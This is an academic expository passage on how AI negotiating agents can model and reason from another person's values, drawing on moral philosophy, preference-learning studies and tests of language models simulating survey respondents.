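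Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy in 2020. The data covered six policies and five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination. Loosening the limits reduced the number of groups from 45 to 8, then 3, then 1. With eight groups, the average distance between the weights of people in the same group was 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone was in one group. A single consensus would have hidden the disagreement between two of the eight groups, one of which ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands as the best policy while the other ranked it as the worst.

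In the European data, the middle setting produced two groups, one mostly Western and the other mostly Eastern but including Italy and Portugal. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that the more religious group was more favourable to divorce and to adoption by same-sex couples. The country figures they used show the opposite, so they probably reversed the labels.

The researchers report that their agreements generally suited individuals better than those from Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. This result follows partly from the study's design, since they measured satisfaction with the same formula that their own method maximises. Splitting people into more groups also tends to bring the shared values closer to each person's own, and putting each of the 876 participants in a separate group would satisfy everyone perfectly without any agreement. The researchers also did not test consent,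 because they derived the limits from the distances between participants and did not ask people how far they would move.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different policies to areas where different groups predominate. They also suggest using the groups to target marketing or electoral campaigns. This would bring back the problem of influence, because campaigners would know which values to appeal to.

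### How a lasting revision differs from a temporary switch

A perspective switch takes computing time and effort to learn about Bob. A lasting revision also requires someone to find out what Alice now wants, obtain her approval, and check the program again. Tzeng and Dignum warn that it may take several years to confirm that a system behaves acceptably in the real world, and a revision could make some of that work out of date. A shared agreement requires information from every member, but it can spare their programs from estimating one another's values each time they consider a rule.

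The consequences of a mistake also differ. If Alice's program misjudges Bob during a switch, it may make him a poor offer, which he can refuse. If it wrongly lowers her own weight on equality, the error affects every decision it makes for her until somebody notices. The program is unlikely to detect the error itself, because its decisions will look right when judged by the new weight.

A switch ends when the program restores Alice's beliefs. A designer can also make a revision technically reversible by storing the old weights, but restoring them will not cancel agreements the program made in the meantime. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that adapt to their users. A single brief interaction rarely changes someone's behaviour for long, but if manipulation leads a person to adopt or trust a robot, that decision may be hard to undo.

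A revision that has changed Alice herself is even harder to reverse. She can read in a log what she used to want, but she may no longer want it. Carroll and colleagues point out that relearning a user's preferences may not help either, because a user the system has already influenced may ask it to carry on.

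## Whether reasoning from values one does not hold is moral reasoning

Researchers in machine ethics try to build artificial moral agents, programs that reason and behave according to moral values. When Alice's program scores a fishing rule by Bob's values, it reasons with values such as equality and benevolence, which are not the values it acts on. Philosophers disagree about whether such a judgement is a moral judgement, and about whether anyone who truly understood Bob's position could remain indifferent to it.

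### Advice from a point of view the speaker does not share

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a kind of remark he called a detached statement. In one of his examples, which McBride (2017) examines in *Detached Statements*, a meat-eater at a dinner party tells his vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." The meat-eater does not think that meat is a reason to refuse a dish. He is telling his friend what to do from a vegetarian's point of view, and the friend knows it. If another vegetarian used the same words to express her own view, her statement would be committed rather than detached.

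In another example, an Orthodox Jew who knows little about Rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it what he should do. The friend can give good advice without sharing the faith. He can also be wrong, because what the law requires does not depend on whether he accepts it. A detached statement can therefore be true or false. It is useful when the listener doesn't know something relevant, such as what the law requires or that a dish contains hidden meat. Lawyers make detached statements when they tell clients how much tax they ought to pay, whether or not the lawyers approve of the tax.

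It is harder to say what kind of "ought" this is. McBride rejects the reading that if you intend to live as a vegetarian, you ought not to eat this dish, because it lets a mere intention create an obligation. On that reading, a man who intends to be a serial killer ought to murder several people.

McBride applies the "ought" to the whole conditional instead. You ought to make sure that, if you intend to live as a vegetarian, you do not eat this dish. The friend can comply by not eating the dish or by giving up vegetarianism. The would-be killer can comply by abandoning his plan, which the moral rule against murder requires him to do. On this reading, a detached statement means that people should act consistently with their intentions. McBride leaves open whether the statement also gives them a reason to act, since philosophers have not settled whether anyone has a reason to be consistent.

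Alice's program makes a similar judgement when it estimates that Bob would do best, by his own values, to accept the first-to-announce rule. The estimate is true or false depending on what Bob values and believes, and it is useful to Alice because she has to make him an offer. But any demand for consistency applies to Bob, since Alice can ignore his values completely without being inconsistent. Bob can also see where his values lead and reconsider whether he holds them, an option the program does not include.

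### Judgements that are supposed to motivate

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement has at least some motivation to act on it. If a woman says she ought to give to charity but feels no inclination to, an internalist will doubt that she believes it. By this test, the meat-eater has not made a moral judgement about the dish, since he may happily eat it himself.

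The Oxford philosopher Richard Hare held an unusually strong version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought that anyone who sincerely agrees that a person ought to do something has an overriding desire that the person do it. The obvious objection is that people often fail to do what they admit they ought to do. Hare at first replied that such people may be psychologically incapable of acting or using "ought" in a weakened sense. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal, 2019) cites the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who knew of nobody else with a thesis as strong as Hare's.

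Hare allowed that people use moral words without this commitment, and he called the results "inverted commas" judgements. Someone who says that a widow ought to wear black may mean only that people in her town expect it. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz, 2009) explains that Hare did not count such judgements as genuinely moral, because they do not prescribe anything. Inverted-commas judgements concern the moral standards current in a society, whereas a detached statement can be made from any point of view, including that of the only vegetarian at the table. Alice's estimate is closer to Raz's examples, because it depends on Bob's own definitions and not on what fishers generally think.

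A program's nearest equivalent to motivation is the effect of a score on its behaviour. Alice's scores affect her program's behaviour by default, but Bob's do so only if the program has a further instruction, such as to offer the rule he is most likely to accept. An internalist could therefore regard judgements from Alice's values, but not those from Bob's, as rough equivalents of moral judgements.

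However, the absence of motivation may not be a reliable test. *Are all normative judgements desire-like?* argues that judgements about what other people should do seem not to motivate those who make them. Alice may think that a fisher on a distant coast ought to treat his crew more fairly and feel no urge to act, but this is still her moral opinion. A better test is whether she endorses the standard behind the judgement. Her program could judge Bob's conduct by her definition of equality or by his. Only the first judgement would express her own view of him, even if neither led her to act.

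### Hare's argument that understanding brings concern

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that nobody can fully represent another person's preferences and remain indifferent to them. If Alice fully represents what it is like to be Bob, with his preferences, she acquires an equally strong preference about what should happen to her if she were in his place. Applied to the two fishers, the argument goes like this:

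1. A moral judgement applies to every situation of the same kind, regardless of who is in which role.
2. If Alice judges that she ought to impose a rule on Bob, she is therefore also prescribing that someone impose it on her in the hypothetical case where she is in Bob's position.
3. In that position she would have his character, beliefs and preferences as well as his boat and income.
4. If she fully knows what she would prefer there, she must now have a preference of the same strength about that hypothetical case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard called this principle Conditional Reflection.
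5. She now has conflicting preferences of her own, and she resolves the conflict by weighing them against each other.

Hare's example is a driver who can park only by moving someone else's bicycle. If the bicycle were his own, he would weigh the trouble of moving it against the trouble of not parking. Hare thought the driver should decide the same way when the bicycle belongs to a stranger, because he has taken on the stranger's preference.

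Rabinowicz extends the argument to a teacher who wants to cycle to work while two students wait for him. The teacher's preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and the students' preferences against it have strengths of 3 and 2. The total is 4 - 3 - 2 = -1, so he ought to drive. This conclusion agrees with preference utilitarianism, the doctrine that people should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected.

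The main objection is to step 4, because knowing about a preference is not the same as having it. A doctor may know exactly how much a patient craves a drug and still not want anyone to supply it, even if she were the patient herself. In Rabinowicz's example, a person can know that she would want to cause pain if she were a sadist, without now wanting to cause pain in that case.

Hare replied that when Alice thinks of the person in Bob's position as "I", she both describes that person and gives weight to what that person wants. If she says she can imagine suffering as Bob does but has no aversion to its happening to her, on Hare's view she has not fully grasped his suffering, or has not really thought of the sufferer as herself.

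This reply is fairly convincing for pain, but less so for values that Alice rejects. Suppose Bob wants to humiliate his rivals. Alice could imagine this wish in detail and still hope that somebody would stop her if she ever came to have it. Hare could insist that she has not fully represented the wish, but then he would be counting a preference as fully known only when the knower shares it, which makes step 4 true by definition.

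Rabinowicz suggests that the principle needs qualifying, and that it may be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about concepts. Daskal defends a restricted version of Hare's argument, which limits what people can consistently judge but does not establish utilitarianism on its own. The restricted version also allows Alice to disagree with Bob about his own interests. If she thinks he fails to recognise his own worth, perhaps because of how others have conditioned him, she may have to give his interests more weight than he does, which a program that simply copies his values would not do.

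Step 5 also has a gap. Alice's original preference is about the actual fishery, while the one she acquires is about an imaginary case in which she is Bob. Imposing the rule satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second, so she has no conflict to resolve.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to fill this gap. Since a moral judgement has to be the same for all the situations, they proposed that a person should adopt the uniform preference that departs least from her original preferences. The answer depends on how she measures the departure, and the possible measures are from the family that Lera-Leri and colleagues used to find a group's shared values. With the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the teacher ends up with the average of 4, -3 and -2, which is -1/3, so he should drive. If only the largest departure matters, he ends up at the midpoint of the extremes, +0.5, and should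 cycle. Minimising the simple sum of the departures doesn't give a single answer for two people, because if their preferences are +3 and -2, every value from -2 to +3 gives the same sum.

Rabinowicz also points out that Euclidean distance gives extra weight to large departures. This looks like a concern for fairness, which utilitarians do not usually share, and he says he cannot explain why their answer should depend on it. The repair therefore adds a principle for balancing people's preferences that Alice could not have discovered just by imagining Bob's preferences.

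Zeno Vendler proposed a simpler way to close the gap. He argued that when Alice imagines being Bob, she is looking at the same situation from a different perspective, not imagining a different situation. The two preferences then concern the same fishery and do conflict. Rabinowicz replied that this undermines step 4, which relied on Alice's concern for herself. If the person she imagines is simply Bob, her self-concern gives her no reason to adopt his preferences.

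Vendler's description fits the perspective switch well. Alice's program scores the actual fishery using Bob's formulas, much as simulation accounts of mind-reading describe, and afterwards it has no new preference on Bob's behalf. Hare could answer that a few formulas fall far short of a full representation of what it is like to be Bob, so this does not refute him. But a designer cannot rely on his argument to make such a program care about the people it models.

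Even a complete representation of Bob would not be enough, because Hare's argument applies only to people who make moral judgements. In Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963), a creditor considers having his debtor imprisoned, while a third man could do the same to the creditor. If the creditor says that he ought to do it, he has to accept that the third man ought to imprison him too, but Hare has no argument against him if he merely decides to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Hare's account, anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements. Alice's program can likewise choose an offer without judging that it ought to make that offer.

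### Directions that only work from where you are

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, David Velleman offers a different explanation of why Bob's verdict might be correct and yet not guide Alice. Suppose Velleman is walking down Fifth Avenue in New York and asks a passer-by the way to Washington Square. The answer "straight ahead" guides him because he is standing in the right place. The statement "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020" expresses the same fact, but he can use it only if he knows that he is David Velleman and that it is noon on that date.

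Velleman thinks reasons work the same way. A fact can be a real reason for people within a perspective, but a statement that it is a reason from that perspective is only a report. Asking whose reasons are the real ones, apart from any perspective, makes no more sense than asking for the correct directions to Washington Square without giving a starting point.

Alice's program makes this change from guidance to report when it switches back. While it is using Bob's values, nothing in the calculation marks the standard as somebody else's, and afterwards the program has to label the result as Bob's.

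The comparison has limits, because Velleman's perspectives belong mainly to communities. On his account, people need to understand one another, so they come to share ways of thinking, feeling and acting, and these shared ways determine what counts as a reason for them. Alice and Bob fish the same water and may belong to the same community. If so, they would share many reasons, and Bob could appeal to those reasons when he asks Alice to take his losses seriously. Velleman does not say that every difference between two people's weights gives them separate moralities.

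### Arguing openly from someone else's beliefs

People can also use other people's values to reason with them. John Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). A secular citizen might argue to a religious neighbour that the neighbour's own faith supports freedom of worship for everyone. The citizen argues from what she believes his doctrine is and tries to show that he can accept a reasonable political view on that basis.

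Rawls required such arguments to be sincere and not manipulative. The citizen has to explain what she is doing and make clear that she does not assert the religious premises herself. Her neighbour can then tell her that she has misunderstood his faith, or that it does not support her conclusion.

Alice's program could meet these conditions. It could tell Bob that it believes he dislikes both fights and races, explain why the first-to-announce rule would avoid them, and ask whether it has understood him correctly. But the conditions apply to how the program uses its estimate of Bob's values, not to how it calculates that estimate. The program could use the same estimate without mentioning his values to him, and choose the argument most likely to persuade him even if it expected him to regret accepting it.

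Rawls defined public reasoning as argument from political values that citizens can reasonably expect one another to accept, and he did not count conjecture as public reasoning. Showing Bob that a rule follows from his own values may get him to agree to it, but it does not show that Alice has treated him fairly.

### How much Bob's verdict should count for Alice

Nothing in Alice's program determines how much weight she should give Bob's verdict. She needs a further principle for that, and different principles can lead to different rules even when she knows his values perfectly.

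Suppose she is considering four new rules, and that someone has found a common scale for the two fishers. The invented scores below show how much better or worse each fisher would do, by their own values, than under the present rules.

| Rule | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses her spot first | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Alice chooses first and gives Bob part of her catch | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
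| They pool the catch and divide it equally | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Bob chooses his spot first | -1 | 14 | 13 | not eligible | -1 |

If Alice cares only about her own score, she should propose that she choose first. Bob gains a little, so he has reason to accept, and his verdict matters to her only because he could refuse.

Hare's argument was meant to support impartial weighing, which counts a gain to Bob as much as an equal gain to Alice. Bob should therefore choose first, because that gives the highest sum, 13, although it leaves Alice worse off than she would be with no agreement.

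Alice would not have to accept that loss in a bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the option with the highest product of their gains, excluding any that would leave someone worse off than having no agreement. Under this rule, she would choose first and give Bob part of her catch.

The fishers might choose differently again if they had to justify the rule to everyone it binds. According to T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, for instance, people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On one simple reading, the person with the lower score has the stronger complaint, so the fishers should choose the rule under which that person does best, which is to pool the catch.

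These principles also need different information about Bob. Impartial weighing requires a common scale, which Hare more or less took for granted but Montes's method does not supply. If all of Bob's scores were half as large, the rule under which Alice chooses first would have the highest sum. The simple version of the duty to justify has the same weakness, and would favour the rule under which Alice shares part of her catch if Bob's scores were twice as large. Nash's method would give the same answer in all these cases, because multiplying Bob's scores by a positive number changes every product in the same proportion.

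Alice also has to decide which of Bob's wishes should count. In the worked example, she believed that he measured his success by his lead over her. Hare left open how to treat preferences about other people's lives, such as a wish that the neighbours ate differently. If Alice discounted Bob's wish to be ahead of her enough to reduce his 14 to below 12, letting him choose first would no longer have the highest sum.

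None of this requires Alice's program to adopt Bob's values. She could make fairness to him one of her own values, with a meaning function that takes his estimated score into account. Bob's verdict would then affect the choice because Alice wanted it to.

If the designer instead built in impartial weighing without telling her, the program could propose that Bob choose first and leave her worse off than if she had never sent it.

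## How well another's values can be known

If Alice's program represents Bob's values incorrectly, it can carry out a perspective switch correctly and still make an offer that Bob will refuse. In the fishery example, most of the program's hand-written rules about Bob copy its rules about Alice, including her definition of benevolence.

### Starting from one's own values

For very basic values, assuming that others share one's own usually works. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that most people could say with confidence that a stranger does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. The risk is projection, wrongly attributing one's own knowledge, habits or values to other people.

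In *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022) tested for projection in an online experiment with 60 people. The participants watched a virtual character search a maze for a book and predicted which way it would turn at a junction. They knew the character could not see where the book was. One group could not see the book either, a second saw it only at the start, and a third saw it throughout.

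People who had not seen the book split evenly between the two directions, while those who had seen it leaned towards the book. With only 20 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.101). The reasons people gave did differ significantly (p = 0.004). Those who had not seen the book mostly reasoned from the character's viewpoint, while those who had seen it mostly reasoned from their own, with explanations such as "It was where the book was". Another participant explained a prediction with "I always read and choose left to right".

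This experiment was about knowledge of a fact, and Alice would probably find it harder to notice that she is projecting a value. She can remember that Bob was elsewhere when she paid her travel costs, but she has no similar event to remember that would show he has a different idea of benevolence. She can't detect the mistake from her program's output either, because using her own formula for Bob produces scores that look just as plausible as those from a formula she has evidence for.

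### Learning what a value means and how much it weighs

Alice's program could instead estimate Bob's values from what he does. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour, assumes the person is competently pursuing a goal, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is the best available. In preference-based learning, people tell the program which of two alternatives they prefer, and it estimates their values from their answers.

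A single reward function would mix what Bob means by a value with how much weight he gives it. The program in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by first learning a meaning function that produces scores for each value, then learning how much weight an individual gives to each of those scores.

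The model's example is a driver choosing between two routes. The short route through the city centre scores -1.8 for efficiency and, because traffic wastes fuel, -2.0 for sustainability. The motorway takes slightly longer and scores -2.1 and -1.2. If efficiency is twice as important to the driver as sustainability, the centre scores 2 × -1.8 - 2.0 = -5.6 and the motorway 2 × -2.1 - 1.2 = -5.4. The motorway has the higher score, so she takes it even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to her.

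These weights have meaning only relative to the scales they multiply. If the program measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be -1.0 and -0.6. The same two-to-one weights would then favour the centre, with a score of -4.6 against -4.8. So Alice cannot work out how much weight Bob gives equality until she has chosen a formula for equality.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied a similar method to data from real people. In a Swiss survey, 388 train travellers each said nine times which of two routes they would take. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes, and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They also defined these values. For example, they counted a route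 as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If it was better in only one of these respects, they left the comparison to the program.

The program can learn little about one traveller's weights from nine choices, so it sorts travellers into groups. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best fit that traveller's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members' choices, and repeats both steps. A single set of weights for everyone fitted 80.7% of the choices and three sets fitted 84.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The table shows the averages over ten runs.

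| Main value | Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups make some sense. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample, though the program had no information about the purpose of anyone's trip.

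The weights on comfort are harder to interpret. When the program used one set of weights for everybody, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this happened because they had left the meaning of comfort open in 28% of cases. If the program filled in those cases with whatever best predicted people's choices, its comfort score no longer measured only comfort.

The learned meanings perfectly matched the definitions the researchers supplied, but nobody had asked the travellers what they meant by comfort. The percentages also measure only how well the weights fit choices already given to the program, and allowing more groups will generally improve that fit.

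In a simulation, researchers know the true weights and can compare them with the ones the program learns. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran two simulations in their 2026 study of individual agents. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk to themselves. The program's weights were within 0.002 of the true ones and correctly predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between randomly chosen courses of action. In the other, drivers crossing part of Shanghai's road network care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the program correctly predicted at least 95% of their preferences.

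The conditions were close to ideal. The simulated agents chose by the kind of weighted sum the program was searching for, and each value meant the same thing for all of them. When learning an agent's weights, the program also had access to that agent's complete decision rule, whereas Alice would see only a sample of what Bob does.

### Different values behind the same choice

Even under these conditions, the program sometimes learned the wrong weights. One type of driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. These weights still led to the same routes, because the faster roads in the simulation also tended to use less fuel. The program therefore could not infer from the driver's choices how much she cared about time and how much about fuel.

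The error would matter if a new road were better for one of the two values and worse for the other. Suppose it scores 1 point higher than the old road for efficiency, 4 points lower for sustainability, and the same for comfort. The new road is better by 0.67 under the driver's true weights, so she takes it, but it is worse by 0.145 under the learned weights, so the program predicts that she will not.

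Alice could make the same mistake if every rule Bob has supported both kept the peace and evened out the catch. She could not tell from his support which of the two he wanted, and might propose a rule that achieves only the other. The program's estimate of the driver's weight on efficiency was off by more than 0.2, and a smaller error could mislead Alice about whether Bob will support her proposal. If his five values are equally important to him, each has a weight of 0.2, and he turns against the proposal if the weight on achievement rises above about 0.30.

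Behaviour also reveals little about how a person ranks the options they pass over. If Bob always picks the first of three rules, he evidently prefers it to the other two, but his choices don't show which of those he likes better. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a program that learns only from behaviour may be able to recognise the best conduct but not compare the alternatives. This is a serious gap for a negotiator, since a bargain often gives neither side its first choice.

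All three studies assume that people largely agree on what each value means. If Bob defines a value differently, the program may misjudge his weights. Suppose one rule gives Alice nothing and gives Dan and Bob 10 each, while another gives Alice and Dan 1 each and Bob 10. Bob chooses the second because it gives everyone something. His formula for equality favours that rule, but Alice's favours the first. A program that used her formula would conclude that he cares little about equality, even though equality was the reason for his choice.

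An action has even more possible explanations if the person may be mistaken. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has good reason to think he made a mistake. Bayesian methods make this reasoning precise by giving each explanation a probability and updating it with new evidence.

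Suppose Alice does not know whether Bob cares about his own gain or about his gain over hers. In the worked example, she assumed the latter. If he cared about his own gain, as she does, his total for the first-to-announce rule would rise from 0.13 to 1.50.

She starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each explanation. Bob then has a choice between taking 4 for himself and leaving her 1, or taking 5 and leaving her 9. He takes the 4. If he cares about his own gain, this is a mistake, and Alice thinks he would make it with a probability of 0.1. If he cares about his gain over hers, he has chosen to be 3 ahead instead of 4 behind, and she gives that choice a probability of 0.9. Her new probability that he cares about relative gain is:

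(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If he makes the same choice again, and any mistakes are independent of each other, the probability rises to about 0.99.

This result depends on what Alice assumed beforehand and how often she expects Bob to make mistakes. If she had given relative gain a probability of only 0.05, the first choice would have raised it to 0.32. If Bob is so careless that the two explanations give his choice probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, her probability for relative gain should rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

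Researchers often calculate such probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, which the train study also used. If two options score a and b, the model gives the probability of choosing the first as:

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

With each unit of catch worth one point, the probability that Bob takes the 4 is 0.27 if he cares about his own gain and 0.999 if he cares about relative gain. If Alice initially thinks the two motives are equally likely, seeing Bob take the 4 would raise her probability that he cares about relative gain from 0.5 to 0.79.

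The calculation also covers only the explanations on Alice's list. Bob may think that she cheated him last season and want to punish her. Suppose she adds this explanation, starts with a probability of one third for each, and thinks a grudge would also lead to his choice with a probability of 0.9. Relative gain and the grudge then both end up at 0.47, and she could never tell them apart by seeing him make the same choice again. She would learn more by seeing what he does when Dan, instead of her, would receive the 1 or the 9. If Bob cares about relative gain in general, he should take the 4 again, but a grudge against Alice gives him no reason to.

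### Inferring one value from another

Even a perfect record of a person's choices would leave out most of the things they care about, because they will never have had an occasion to show how they feel about them. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting these values from a limited sample the value generalisation problem. His proposed solution relies on people valuing many things because they expect them to lead to something else they value. For example, an observer who knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu, and that she thinks a vaccine would help, can infer that she values being vaccinated. The observer can also infer from her vaccination that she wants to avoid the flu.

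De Font-Reaulx expresses the total value of an outcome o like this:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on a further outcome x is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o does not, using the person's own probabilities. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at -100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact of being vaccinated is then -5 - (-20) = 15. If she also values having an injection at -3 for its own sake, the total value of being vaccinated is 12. If she believed she was immune, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to get the injection.

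A program that recorded only that Miriam likes being vaccinated would leave out her reason. If somebody invented a pill that protected her equally well, the program would have no basis for predicting that she would want it.

Alice could use the same method to predict Bob's view of a rule that nobody has tried. If she knows that he values his boat and thinks fights damage boats, she can infer that he will see an advantage in any rule that prevents fights. But to do this she needs to know his beliefs as well as his values. Inferring values from actions is less certain, since Miriam might have been vaccinated to protect an elderly relative or because her employer required it.

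De Font-Reaulx argues that this structure makes human values far more predictable than AI researchers commonly assume, and he is convincing about catastrophes and scorpions, which threaten things that nearly everyone wants. The method is less helpful when people's basic values differ. Alice may know that Bob wants both peace and a good catch without knowing how much of one he would give up for the other. De Font-Reaulx presents a philosophical argument and a formula but has not tested how accurately a program could infer values this way.

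He also leaves open what a program should do when a person's values depend on a false belief, as when someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless. If Alice wants to predict whether Bob will accept an offer, she should use the beliefs he actually has. If Bob has asked her program to choose a rule for him, the program may serve him better by using the facts.

### Inferring values from emotions

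Alice could learn something from Bob's emotions about how he values outcomes he did not choose. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for a program to infer values from emotions. It defines a person as joyful about an action if they believe the action brought about something they value that was not the case before.

An observer often knows which event set off a person's emotion but not which of the event's consequences the person cares about. In the paper's example, a robot sees its user become distressed after dropping a cup of coffee. The user may care about the cup or the coffee. Later the robot sees the user drop an empty cup without distress. It infers that the user does not care about the cup, and so must have been upset about the coffee.

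The robot infers the user's values by building arguments. From the first incident, it builds one argument that the user values the cup and another that the user values the coffee. These two arguments attack each other, because the method assumes that each emotion concerns only one value. From the second incident, it builds an argument that the user does not value the cup, which defeats the argument that the user does. Each new observation can add arguments, so a conclusion may change.

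In the same way, Alice may see that Bob is angry after losing a race and wonder whether he minds the smaller catch or the defeat. If he later loses a race but still gets an equally good spot and stays cheerful, he was probably angry about the catch. He could have been angry about both, but the method assumes he wasn't. The method identifies what a person values and leaves the relative importance of those things to future work, so Alice could not use it to estimate Bob's weights. Luo and colleagues also treat values as similar to goals and desires, but having coffee is much more specific than a value such as equality. Their short paper does not include an experiment.

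### Guessing from the group a person belongs to

If Alice knows little about Bob beyond his age, education and where he lives, she could ask a language model how a person like him would judge a rule. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested the accuracy of such guesses by giving four language models the demographic details of real survey respondents and having the models answer as those people would. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The questions came from a survey of social attitudes in the United States and from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

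The accuracy of such a guess means little without a comparison, because some answers are so common that anyone could predict them. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic details, along with several statistical models based on the same information. On the American questions, language models at best matched the lookup table, and the statistical models did better. On the questions about values across countries, the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. They still scored lower when the researchers gave partial credit for close answers.

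The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explains only about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Knowing a real person's politics therefore reduces the typical error in predicting their confidence in banks by less than 1%. If the models' answers were accurate, it would reduce that error by up to about 43%.

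On average, the larger models solved neither problem and stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. Chen and colleagues report that models can reproduce the overall distribution of a population's answers reasonably well, so a company that checks only that distribution may not notice how poorly the models predict individuals. Their findings apply to models that know only a person's demographic details. A model that had read Bob's messages or seen his past choices might do much better.

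People who rely on real differences between groups can also misjudge individuals. In the train study, business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, but only a little over half of all business travellers belonged to that group. Shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as in the sample, but only about one in five belonged to it, so a program that assumed every shopper put cost first would be wrong about most of them.

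### Asking

Alice can avoid much of this guesswork by asking Bob. She can also ask separately what a value means to him and how much it matters to him, which his choices alone may not reveal. The 2026 method for societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses both kinds of question. An agent compares two courses of action and says which one fits each value better and which one it prefers overall. The researchers tested the method in simulated environments, so they have not yet shown how well people would answer.

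Questions like these would clear up the misunderstanding about the three fishers. If Alice asked Bob which outcome was more equal, he would choose the one in which everyone gets something, and she would find out that he does not share her formula. She could then ask which of the two rules he would prefer if he lost part of his catch under the more equal one, and learn something about how much he values equality.

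The answers can also show whether a shared definition is possible. The method scores how well a proposed meaning function agrees with people's comparisons, with 1 meaning complete agreement. If Alice and Bob give opposite answers about which of two outcomes is more equal, any formula that ranks one outcome above the other will contradict one of them, so it can score only 0.5 on that comparison. A persistently low score would be a reason for the program not to use one definition for both people.

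The number of questions needed depends on how simple the definition is. In their study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value's score is a weighted sum of features, comparisons among one more example than there are features can be enough to recover the score. For a score based on three features of a road, four routes could be enough. But the examples have to be well chosen, and the answers have to state exactly how much better one route is than another. In practice, the researchers used 7,000 comparisons for each value in the driving simulation. Neither of the fishers' formulas for equality is a weighted sum of incomes, so Alice could not assume that a few questions would be enough.

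Bob's answers may depend on how she words the questions, and he may have reasons to exaggerate. She can check them against his choices, his reactions and his other values, especially where the answer would change her offer. She mainly needs to know whether he would accept earning 5 less than her every season if that ended the fights, and she can decide whether to propose the first-to-announce rule without knowing his complete value position.

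## Whether borrowed values stay borrowed

Even with a good estimate of Bob's values, Alice needs her program to return to her own values before it makes an offer. A developer can check this in a program like the one Montes built by following its steps, but with agents built on language models, researchers have to measure whether it happens.

### What the saved copy guarantees

Montes's program saves a copy of Alice's belief base before it switches to Bob's perspective, then loads the copy afterwards. This restores her values exactly, however much Bob's differ from hers and however often the program has switched. A person who has spent a month arguing someone else's case can't be sure that their own values are unchanged.

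The program can't lose new information during the switch either, at least when it is explaining another agent's action, because Montes made the whole explanation routine run within a single step of the BDI agent's reasoning cycle. If a storm warning arrives while Alice's program is reasoning as Bob, the program records it after restoring her beliefs. If the routine were spread over several steps, the program might add the warning to its estimate of Bob's beliefs and lose it when it restored Alice's.

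When an agent reasons from another's point of view, it is supposed to keep some of the conclusions as its own beliefs. In the Hanabi experiment, the players stored every explanation at once, so when Cathy's program worked out from Alice's hint that Cathy's card was a red 4, it kept that both as Cathy's own belief and as one to attribute to Alice. In the fishery, Alice's program might infer from Bob's avoiding the northern spot that the fish have left. She would then expect a smaller catch there, which could change her scores for the rules, but her formula for equality would stay the same.

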